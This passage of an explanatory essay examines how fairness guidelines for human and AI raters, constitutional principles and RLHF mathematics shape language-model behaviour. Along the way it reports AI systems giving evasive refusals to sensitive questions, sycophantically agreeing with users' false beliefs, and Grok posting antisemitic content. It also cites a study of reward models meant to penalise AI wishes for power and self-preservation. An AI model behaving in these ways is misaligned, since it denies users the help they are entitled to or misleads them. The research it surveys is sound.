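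People may also change their standard because they know they are training a machine. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from the researchers' university, WashU. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when it cost them money.

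An even split is an unusually clear standard of fairness, so the result may not carry over to written answers. If it does, a rater who would overlook a slightly unfair remark from a friend might mark down the same remark from a model. A guideline written to correct for careless raters would then encourage a strictness that many raters already tended toward.

### Disagreements about other things

Much of the disagreement between raters has little to do with fairness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

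The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, sometimes assigning several to one pair. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in an answer, which some raters miss or take less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same examples independently.

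Disagreements over refusals are the most relevant to fairness. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements were between two ways of declining or correcting a request. For example, one prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and then rejected the assumption. Here too, a rule against stereotypes would not determine which answer is better.

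Raters' preferences about length can affect fairness. An answer that weighs both cases, like B in the deposit dispute, will often be longer than one that picks a side, so a rater who likes short answers may favour the one-sided answer without caring about tenants. The HelpSteer3-Preference guideline breaks ties in favour of shorter answers, which could have this effect by accident. A preference for thorough answers would favour the balanced answer instead.

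When raters disagree about a pair, developers often keep the majority's verdict and treat the other verdicts as noise. Some drop the pair, as NVIDIA did with high-disagreement samples in the public version of HelpSteer2. This removes many disagreements about style, but probably also some about what is fair.

### A guideline for each role

Whether the 40 raters who chose B were wrong depends on what the company wanted from them. Of the three roles Coyne describes, extending the designers' judgment needs the most detailed guideline. For the deposit dispute, it might read: "Do not take a side between private parties unless the facts settle the matter. Hold a tenant and a landlord to the same standard of evidence. Mark down generalisations about either." It should include worked examples, some in which the tenant is right and some in which the landlord is. Even this guideline doesn't settle which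 answer in the invented pair is better, because A breaks the first rule and B breaks the third, so the company also has to decide which fault is worse.

Under this role, Coyne would have the company choose raters likely to reproduce its judgments, test them against answers its own staff have marked, and overrule them when they get a case wrong. A split of 60 to 40 is then a sign that the instructions are unclear or that some raters are ignoring them.

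To supply evidence, raters need a question about something other than what the company wants. Part of the deposit dispute is about law, for example whether a landlord has to prove damage. The guideline could ask, "Given what you know of tenancy law, is this answer correct?" and the company should put that question to people who know the law. If the law clearly supports the tenant, answer A may be accurate rather than a case of taking sides.

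To learn about a community's standards, the company could ask raters, "Would most people where you live consider this answer fair to both parties?" Coyne recommends a representative pool for this, or people who are good at judging local opinion. The company should not screen them for agreement with its staff or with one another, and if 60% favour answer A, it should record that percentage rather than only that A won. But guesses about other people have their own bias. In the study by Lerner and colleagues, LGBTQ+ raters' own opinions matched their guesses about the average American 73% of the time, compared with 90% for raters over 67. Asking a representative sample for their own views may therefore be safer.

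When raters hold authority, their verdict counts because of who they are, and it does not have to be correct. The guideline should state what their answer will decide, as in "Should the assistant take the tenant's side in disputes like this one?" Coyne thinks that a single rater lacks this authority. A group might have it if the company draws its members at random from the public or makes the group representative, agrees to be bound by the result, and does not coach the group or test it against an answer key.

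On this view, answer A has won a vote. That is an uncomfortable way to settle a question of fairness, because landlords would be a small minority in most random samples and could lose every such vote. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when the losers have other chances to win. A company could instead give each group equal weight, though it would still have to decide which groups get a vote. Lerner and colleagues tried something similar by letting classifiers trained on different groups' labels vote. This method predicted the judgments of 9 out of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics significantly better than a single classifier trained on all the labels, and none significantly worse.

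Coyne treats ratings of offensiveness as evidence about community standards, and ratings on politically controversial matters as an exercise of authority, because decisions with a wide political effect need public input. Fairness can involve offensiveness, political controversy and plain fact, so Coyne's advice to split a broad value into separate questions suits it well. The company must then combine the answers, and Coyne concedes that the framework does not settle how.

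In practice, instructions to raters rarely distinguish between these roles. InstructGPT's instructions called for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that they did not specify whose standards applied. Coyne also warns against claiming that raters have one role while using them in another. If a company presents its raters as representing the public but has removed those who disagree with its staff, it shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide.

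It is uncertain how far the wording of a question can move raters from one role to another. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested a comparable change, but with pairs of short trips by a vehicle in a simple game instead of pairs of answers. The researchers wanted people to judge the trips by a particular criterion, such as the points the vehicle collected or how close its moves came to the best available. Training people in a criterion made them follow it closely. Changing only the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some criteria and settings. In a follow-up, people trained in one criterion failed to apply it in a new domain, perhaps from fatigue. A sentence about the rater's role is therefore unlikely to be enough without training or examples.

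### Guidelines that changed in 2025

Several attempts to change what companies count as fair became public in 2025. Reports on these attempts do not compare labels or model answers from before and after a change, so they do not show whether the changes affected a model.

In September 2025 Politico reported on guidelines for people who rate Apple's AI at the contractor Transperfect. The older version listed intolerance as harmful and described it as "characterized by a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" (MobileSyrup, 2025). The March 2025 version dropped that passage and a mention of systemic racism. It still called discrimination harmful, but it listed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as controversial. According to 9to5Mac, the new version also added DEI policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+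 rights. It gave raters more detail on questions about Donald Trump without changing how the model should ultimately behave towards him.

Apple and Transperfect denied the report. 9to5Mac calls their denials strong, then adds "sort of". AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* defends the changes as routine updates to a list of current topics and finds nothing in the report suggesting that Apple set out to please Trump.

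Whatever Apple's motive, the new text could plausibly change some choices. Suppose one answer praises a company's diversity programme and another gives the arguments for and against it. Under the old definition, a rater might have read the second answer as reluctance to embrace diversity. Under the new one, the same rater would probably prefer it, because the definition now treats the topic as controversial. Of the four meanings of fairness, the guideline moved towards presenting each side. To find out whether the labels changed, Apple would need comparable groups of raters to judge the same pairs, one group under each version.

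The US government intervened later, through its own purchasing. In July 2025, the White House issued *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that calls DEI a threat to reliable AI. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, and that the order defines this bias in terms of DEI, critical race theory and "transgenderism". Trump said the goal was AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

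The order's definition of DEI covers discrimination by race or sex, which a tester can look for with a swap test, and the distortion of facts, which a tester can check against evidence. It also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company turning this definition into a rater guideline would have to decide whether explaining such a concept to a user who asked about it counts as incorporating it. If raters marked down every such explanation, the model could learn to avoid one side's ideas, which would be hard to reconcile with strict impartiality.

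xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was also concerned about progressive bias. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports, citing Business Insider, that internal reviewers were instructed to challenge the chatbot's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. If there were no similar instructions for conservative topics, these were partisan by the standard of equal treatment. Someone who believes that chatbots start out with a progressive bias could defend the instructions as a correction.

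Grok's behaviour changed abruptly in July 2025. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated the chatbot's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Standing instructions like these go directly to the model and can take effect without new ratings or training. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too, but the episode offers no way to separate the reviewers' influence from that of the new instructions.

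## What happens when an AI rater is given a different principle

To compare two versions of a guideline with human raters, a company would have to pay two groups to judge the same thousands of pairs. With an AI rater, a researcher can change one sentence in a prompt and run the program again. Several teams have trained models this way, which tests more of the path from guideline to model behaviour than the labelling experiments did.

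### Swapping the principle

1. A model writes two answers to one prompt. Some randomness in its choice of words makes the answers differ.
2. The researcher shows the AI rater the conversation, a principle and both answers, set out as a multiple-choice question with options A and B.
3. The researcher records the rater's choice, or the probability it assigns to each letter. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label is 75% for A and 25% for B.
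4. The researcher trains a reward model on the labelled pairs and uses it to train an assistant, or trains the assistant directly with DPO.
5. The researcher returns to step 2 with a different principle, keeps the prompts, answers and training settings the same, and compares the finished models.

For the deposit dispute, the first run might use the principle "Choose the answer that holds both parties to the same standard", and the second "Choose the answer that better protects the party with less power". If only the second model sided with tenants, and perhaps with employees and patients too, the principle would be the likely cause. The researcher would still have to repeat the training a few times to rule out chance.

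Developers usually give the AI rater a list of principles and draw one at random for each pair of answers, so the reward model learns roughly the average of the rater's verdicts across the list. Suppose a list has 16 principles, and rewriting one raises the rater's probability of preferring answer A from 0.3 to 0.7 on some type of question. The average label then rises by 0.4/16, or 2.5 percentage points. A single fairness clause in a long list may therefore have little effect even if the rater applies it perfectly.

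### From sixteen principles to one

The procedure comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used it to train an assistant without human labels for harm. Human raters supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and an AI rater supplied about 183,000 for harmlessness. In an earlier stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to similar principles, and the assistant learned from the rewrites. Many of the AI rater's 16 principles overlapped. Under one of them, the rater chose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

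With too much training, the assistant began to overreact. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it reasonably said no and called the idea deeply harmful, but then told the user that they were valued and worthy and that it was there to listen. It added similar reassurance to its answers to most hostile prompts, and some of its other answers were too harsh. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to steer the rater away from over-reactive and accusatory answers. They thought this helped, but they judged by reading samples and also tried other remedies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

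A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran a much cleaner comparison, using the same questions and answers and changing only the principles. They wanted a reward model that would give low scores to answers in which an AI expressed a wish for power, self-preservation, self-replication, risk or an identity of its own. The AI rater used principles written for each of these five traits for one version, and nine principles about the good of humanity for the other, such as choosing the answer that someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

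The specific principles worked slightly better on the traits they named. The general principles came close to matching them on several of those traits but did poorly on the wish for an identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. A rater who cares about humanity has no obvious reason to object when an AI claims an identity. The general principles were better for judging ordinary harm, however, as measured on 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had all agreed.

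If fairness works the same way, "be fair" would give a reward model a broad but vague sense of fairness, while "do not assume a tenant is careless" would work well in cases about tenants and perhaps less well elsewhere. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important questions of value to "an opaque AI model". An AI rater told only to "be fair" would have to define fairness from its own training, and the developer might never see that definition.

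Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants with the general principles, which became reluctant to express opinions. When asked whether it would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", one assistant replied that AI systems should not give opinions on social and moral issues like immigration. None of the nine principles mentions politics. An assistant trained on Anthropic's earlier principles did not show the same neutrality across tests of personality, belief and ideology.

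The principles may not be the only reason the two assistants differed, because their reward models had also learned from different questions and answers. The general version's questions were about problematic traits in AI, so its training data probably included many answers in which an AI disclaimed any desires, and it may have extended that habit to opinions. A version without any human data on helpfulness went further, becoming evasive after its performance peaked at about 250 steps of training.

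### A constitution drafted by the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared two whole constitutions. One was the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models at the time. For the other, 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After moderation, the list contained 275 statements.

The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. They sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

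consensus score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group supports it. It scores 0.49 if 98% of the first group and 50% of the second support it, even when the first group is large enough to give it a comfortable majority overall. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution.

This rule affects which idea of fairness enters the constitution. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the two groups strongly disagreed about whether "AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Such a divisive statement would be unlikely to reach 0.72, whereas nearly everyone can agree to "be unbiased". The public constitution put more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, though about half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's text. The procedure was designed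 to protect minorities of opinion, but it probably favoured presenting each side over protecting the weaker party.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. On a test of general knowledge, the public model scored 72.3% and the company model 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Raters found them about equally helpful. Their harm scores differed by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, which was barely significant. It is unclear which model was less harmful, because the paper labels the score harmfulness in its table and harmlessness in its text.

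The two models differed more consistently on social bias. BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, includes questions about people from different groups that can't be answered from the text provided. A model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The public model had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large drop for disability. This fits the clause about access, but the two texts differed in dozens of places, and the nine results come from a single pair of models.

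The researchers also tested the models' political opinions. Neither model leaned more liberal or conservative than the other, but the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. Declining more often could also explain part of its improvement on BBQ, where "can't tell" is the right answer when a question gives too little information.

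The public model did not decline every kind of question, though. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence that the landing was real, while the company model refused to answer. The public model seems to have applied "objective" differently to facts and to politics. That distinction is sensible, but a model that declines political questions doesn't help someone who wants to hear both sides. A test that checks only for a left or right lean would miss this problem.

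### Phrasing and detail

The two constitutions differed in style as well as content, since the public's rules more often described what to do and Anthropic's more often what to avoid. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such phrasing matters. The researchers gathered 185 principles from sources including Anthropic's constitution, public suggestions and theories of human values. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, used each principle to choose between the answers in 1,800 conversations, and the researchers compared its choices with people's.

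On average, the AI rater's choices matched people's 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for principles that said what an answer should be as for principles that said what it should avoid. If the negative principles matched 55% of the time, for example, the positive ones would match about 61%. But the comparison wasn't between two wordings of the same principle. Rules against giving financial advice and for caution about medical advice matched people's choices least, and their content may matter more than their phrasing.

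Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained a model on 11,230 conversations labelled under Anthropic's 58 principles. To test whether the model followed them, they had Llama-3-8B compare its answers with those of the model they had started from. The trained model won 63% of comparisons under a principle against aggression, where 50% would mean no change. It won only 35% and 29% under two principles about equality, so it looked worse on equality than the original model, even though the 58 principles included equality.

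The researchers suggest that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than abstract, positive ideals. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two equality principles was itself phrased negatively. The AI rater may also have used each principle to label too few pairs, only about 190 for each of the 58 if the researchers drew principles evenly. But a model trained with a shorter list of 15 principles, which included one of the equality principles and would have raised its share to about 750 pairs, did no better. Its win rate under that principle was 25%, compared with 29% for the longer list, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI rater may have been too weak to apply such an abstract idea, which would make both its labels and its verdicts on the finished model unreliable.

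More detailed instructions don't necessarily help either. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger Llama model to score answers from 0 to 9 under six different prompts. Each set of scores was turned into preference pairs and used to train the same small model with DPO, keeping the user prompts and the number of pairs the same.

| What the AI rater was asked to do | Average benchmark score |
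|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Score one answer at a time | 43.45 |
| Score two answers together | 41.47 |
| Score two, with a general guideline | 41.30 |
| Score two and explain | 41.75 |
| Score two and explain, with the general guideline | 41.23 |
| Score two and explain, with a detailed checklist | 40.33 |

The general guideline only described levels of quality, such as "Strong response with minor room for improvement" for a 6 or 7. Adding it to the plain two-answer prompt lowered the average by 0.17 points, which is too little to mean much without repeated runs. The checklist lowered the average slightly more. A smaller model had written four to seven yes-or-no questions for each user prompt, and the rater had to base its scores on the number of yeses. He and colleagues suspect that this narrowed what the rater considered.

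Scoring answers one at a time rather than in pairs made a difference of about 2 points, more than any of the guidelines did. The layout of a form affected human raters too, so a developer who changes the wording of a principle and the format together won't know which mattered. These results are of limited use for fairness because the benchmarks cover chat, coding, mathematics and reasoning, and a prompt could raise the average score while making the model more one-sided.

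### When written principles collide

A company's full statement of principles is much longer than the lists in these experiments, and its parts can conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, for example, each contain more than one standard of fairness.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for such conflicts. The researchers took more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value, then measured how much the scores varied between models. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests produced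 large differences.

One request was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One OpenAI model stressed social equity and another stressed the market. When three AI evaluators checked the answers against the Model Spec, both counted as violations of its rules to "assume an objective point of view" and not to have an agenda. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a truly neutral position exists in such cases. If they are right, an AI rater comparing these two answers could not use those rules to choose between them and would choose according to its own leaning.

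Conflicts of this kind were more common where OpenAI's models disagreed with one another. All five models failed the check on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. This is a correlation, because nobody rewrote the Model Spec and trained new models. Some of the failures may also come from the evaluators.

Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found them in 35.5% and 36.5%. The three evaluators' agreement beyond chance was 0.42, compared with 0.78 for Röttger and colleagues' human raters under a detailed guideline. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but giving AI raters a long text evidently doesn't make them interpret it the same way. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum the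 model supplied because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science was itself inaccurate.

Models from the same company tended to give most values similar priority, but differences in how models prioritized "social equity and justice" followed company lines less clearly. If a company's written principles determined how its models treat equity, we would expect models from the same company to be similar on this value too.

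An AI rater's verdict depends on how the principles are combined as well as on what they say. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) took principles that a model had inferred from preference data and applied them in two ways. In one, a language model acted as the judge. In the other, a majority vote across the principles decided the verdict. The two methods agreed on 73% of pairs. Votes from different models also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from the same model. A developer who replaces the AI rater with a newer model may therefore change the labels without changing the principles.

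Companies can also use their principles without a rater. Zhang and colleagues mention deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns the rules themselves and reasons about them before answering. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues had models read synthetic documents about a set of principles before the usual alignment training. In a toy example, one set of documents attributed a taste for certain cheeses to their affordability, and another attributed it to support for America. Two models, each given one set, then had the same training on cheese preferences, and each picked up the broader value from its own documents. If this works for fairness, two companies could train on the same ratings and still get models with different dispositions.

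That may not last through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related test with documents about misaligned AI. The effects tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and they did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tasks. The documents were not about a company's principles, so this is only a reason for caution.

### What carries over to human raters

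An AI rater rereads the principle before every pair, while a person typically reads a guideline at the start, remembers some of it and gets tired. Experiments that compare people with models can miss this difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, people saw the instruction before every text, so they had little chance to forget it.

A single AI rater applies one reading of "fair" to all of a company's labels, while a hundred people apply several, some of which cancel out. So changing a fairness principle probably has a larger and more uniform effect with an AI rater than with a crowd, at least if the model is capable enough to apply it. Current models are far more capable than Llama-3-8B, which struggled with equality. A human workforce would behave more like a single AI rater if the company selected people who agreed with its staff and coached them closely.

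AI raters have their own views too, as the evaluators of the Model Spec showed, but a developer can't assume that these match the views of any particular group of people. The experiments with AI raters are good evidence that changing the text can change a trained model, sometimes in ways the text doesn't mention, but poor evidence of how large the change would be with human raters, or even of its direction when the principle is as vague as "be fair".

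Anthropic's work also contains some direct evidence about human raters. Before Constitutional AI, the company had asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless answer, and the resulting assistant often replied to sensitive questions with phrases like "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues think this instruction probably led workers to favour evasive answers, since these are hard to fault for harm. Another possible cause is that workers were picking the more harmful answer at each step, which may have steered the conversations.

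For later tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The assistant trained for harmlessness then lost much of its lead over one trained only to be helpful. The new instruction is a plausible reason, but Anthropic had also switched from workers on Upwork and MTurk to workers from Surge AI. It used the new instruction only to test models, so the reward model for the harmlessness-trained assistant still learned from the old labels. To complete the experiment, Anthropic would have needed to collect new training labels from the same kind of workers and train a second assistant on them.

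The instruction also affects which model looks safest. Kundu and colleagues measured harm in two ways. The evasive assistant, trained without helpfulness data, appeared the least harmful of the three they compared on an automatic score based on people's ratings of how harmful a conversation was. But when crowdworkers compared answers under the instruction to penalise evasion, the same assistant's harmlessness rating fell late in training. A company that changed its fairness guideline for both training and testing could have the same problem, because the new test would favour the behaviour the new guideline had taught.

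## How training can enlarge a small tilt in the labels

In the deposit dispute between a tenant and a landlord, 60 of 100 raters chose the answer that sided with the tenant. A model trained on such choices could side with tenants almost every time, rather than about 60% of the time, because the usual training method can multiply a small difference in reward. This could happen even if the raters were careful and the reward model fitted their choices exactly.

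### From 60 raters in 100 to 98% of answers

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Each answer has a score, or reward, *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r_A* − *r_B*)))

Buyl and colleagues' formula for weighing principles has the same mathematical form. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If 60% of raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between A's score and the alternative's is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.405.

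The developer then trains the assistant to earn high rewards. An assistant that pursued reward alone would tend to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so *r* − β ln(P_trained / P_start) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives

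P_trained(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(*r* / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives the odds between them:

trained odds = starting odds × exp((*r_A* − *r_B*) / β)

If the gap is ln 1.5, the last factor is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the results for a starting model that takes each side equally often.

| β | Odds of siding with the tenant | Share of answers siding with the tenant | Share if raters had split 51 to 49 |
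|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | over 99.9% | 69% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, the model always gives the answer the majority prefers, even if the majority is only 51%. The paper's experiments used values of β from 0.1 to 1, so the 98% in the table does not depend on an unusual setting.

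The formula describes the end point of full optimisation, but developers often stop training earlier. The example also allows only two kinds of answer and gives every answer of one kind the same reward. Real answers that side with the tenant differ in length, accuracy and tone, and a gap of 0.405 could be small beside the rewards for those qualities. If a third kind of answer, such as a request for photographs, earned a higher reward than either, the assistant would seldom take a side, but the odds between the two sides would still be 58 to 1 when it did.

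Switching to DPO doesn't avoid the problem because, as explained in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), it aims at the same optimum under its assumptions. The paper also distinguishes error from limited data and imperfect training, which can shrink as the data grow, from error caused by the objective itself, which can remain however many raters the developer hires. According to the paper, the optimum is not always more one-sided than people's answers, because it also depends on the rewards and the starting model.

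### What the starting model contributes

A β of 1 reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model favors neither side. Suppose the starting model sides with the tenant in only 20% of deposit disputes. Training on the same ratings raises this to 27% with β at 1, and to 94% with β at 0.1. If the model starts at 1%, the results are 1.5% and 37%. Depending on β and the starting model, the same ratings can therefore produce an assistant that usually sides with the landlord or one that almost always sides with the tenant.

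Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority's preference, preference collapse. To look for it, they generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small models from Meta, and calculated how the starting model divided its probability between the two answers. An answer's share was often close to 0 or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. One reason may be that the answers differed in length. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

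This test compares two exact texts rather than two positions. A model may give any particular 200-word defence of the landlord a tiny probability and still defend landlords often, in thousands of different wordings. The result supports the mathematics but doesn't measure how often a trained assistant drops a minority's view altogether.

To correct this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, designed so that an optimally trained model's answers would split in the same proportions as the reward model's preferences. The plain version failed to produce natural text, so they applied the bonus only to answers that the starting model considered reasonably likely. With β at 1, this reduced their mismatch measure from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

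Matching the split in the raters' verdicts is not obviously fair either. It preserves the minority's view across all conversations, but each user sees only one answer. Two tenants with identical facts could get opposite verdicts, which someone who wants like cases treated alike would surely reject.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out more generally when training strengthens a trait. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share *p* of the starting model's answers have the trait, and those answers earn a higher average reward by some gap, then light training changes the share by roughly

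*p*(1 − *p*) × gap / β

If the model starts at 50% and β is 1, this gives 0.25 × 0.405, or about 10 percentage points, in line with the table. If it starts at 1%, the change is about 25 times smaller. Ratings therefore influence the model most where it was undecided, which may well include contested questions of fairness.

With stronger training, the average gap no longer reliably predicts the outcome. The factor exp(*r*/β) gives so much weight to the highest rewards that a few exceptional answers can decide it. In principle, a few very well-argued replies for the landlord could make the assistant favor the landlord even if most pro-landlord replies scored badly.

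Counting which side wins most comparisons can mislead too. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average gap equals the average log odds across pairs with one answer of each kind. Imagine ten such pairs. In nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the answer that favours the tenant. In the tenth, the answer favouring the tenant contains a bad legal error, and only 2% prefer it. The nine wins contribute 0.405 each and the one loss contributes −3.89, so the average is slightly below zero, and light training would push the assistant very slightly towards the landlord.

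Shapira and colleagues then tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

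This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, though choosing the best of several replies is only a stand-in for training. It also suggests that an assistant could learn to side with whoever is asking, because raters who like agreement would favour the tenant when a tenant asks and the landlord when a landlord asks. A tester could easily miss this, since the assistant would look balanced when its replies are averaged over all users.

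### One score for several standards

The 60 raters who chose the tenant's side did so for different reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such differences hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include a rater's identity, income or reading of the instructions.

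A standard reward model provably combines raters' different standards by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the other available answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and it covers the order of the rewards rather than their exact size. An answer's rank therefore depends on which other answers are available. If the balanced answers in a dataset often contain careless remarks, answers that take the tenant's side will rise in the ranking even if no one has argued for tenants.

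Another consequence is that the strength of a preference counts for little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, but for a minority the information could decide whether they can afford college.

Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of satisfaction when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. On average, mentioning it raises satisfaction by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But the answer without it wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward gap is −ln 4, or about −1.39. If the model starts out mentioning the grant in half its answers, training with a β of 0.5 reduces that to about 6%, and a β of 0.1 reduces it to about one in a million. No rater wanted to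 harm poorer students, and every rater would have been following a guideline that said only "choose the more helpful answer".

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal who cares more, which limits the obvious repair of giving those people more weight. They also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under the Borda count, raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

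To study the effect of mixed standards, the researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. The harmlessness raters had a clear standard that was almost fully effective by itself, but they lost much of their influence because the developer pooled their choices with choices made for another purpose.

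Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that raters applied different standards. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could use this method to discover that raters disagree about what "fair" means without knowing which rater held which view.

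The method also lets the developer rank answers by the low end of their range, which favours answers that do not score badly under any standard. In another version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer was preferred from 32.1% to 13.4%, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. For a dispute between two people, however, the answer least likely to score badly under any standard could be one that says very little.

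### When a word gets the penalty

In the cases so far, the reward model has measured the raters' preference correctly. But it can also attach the preference to the wrong feature, so that a rule written to protect a group lowers the reward for mentioning that group.

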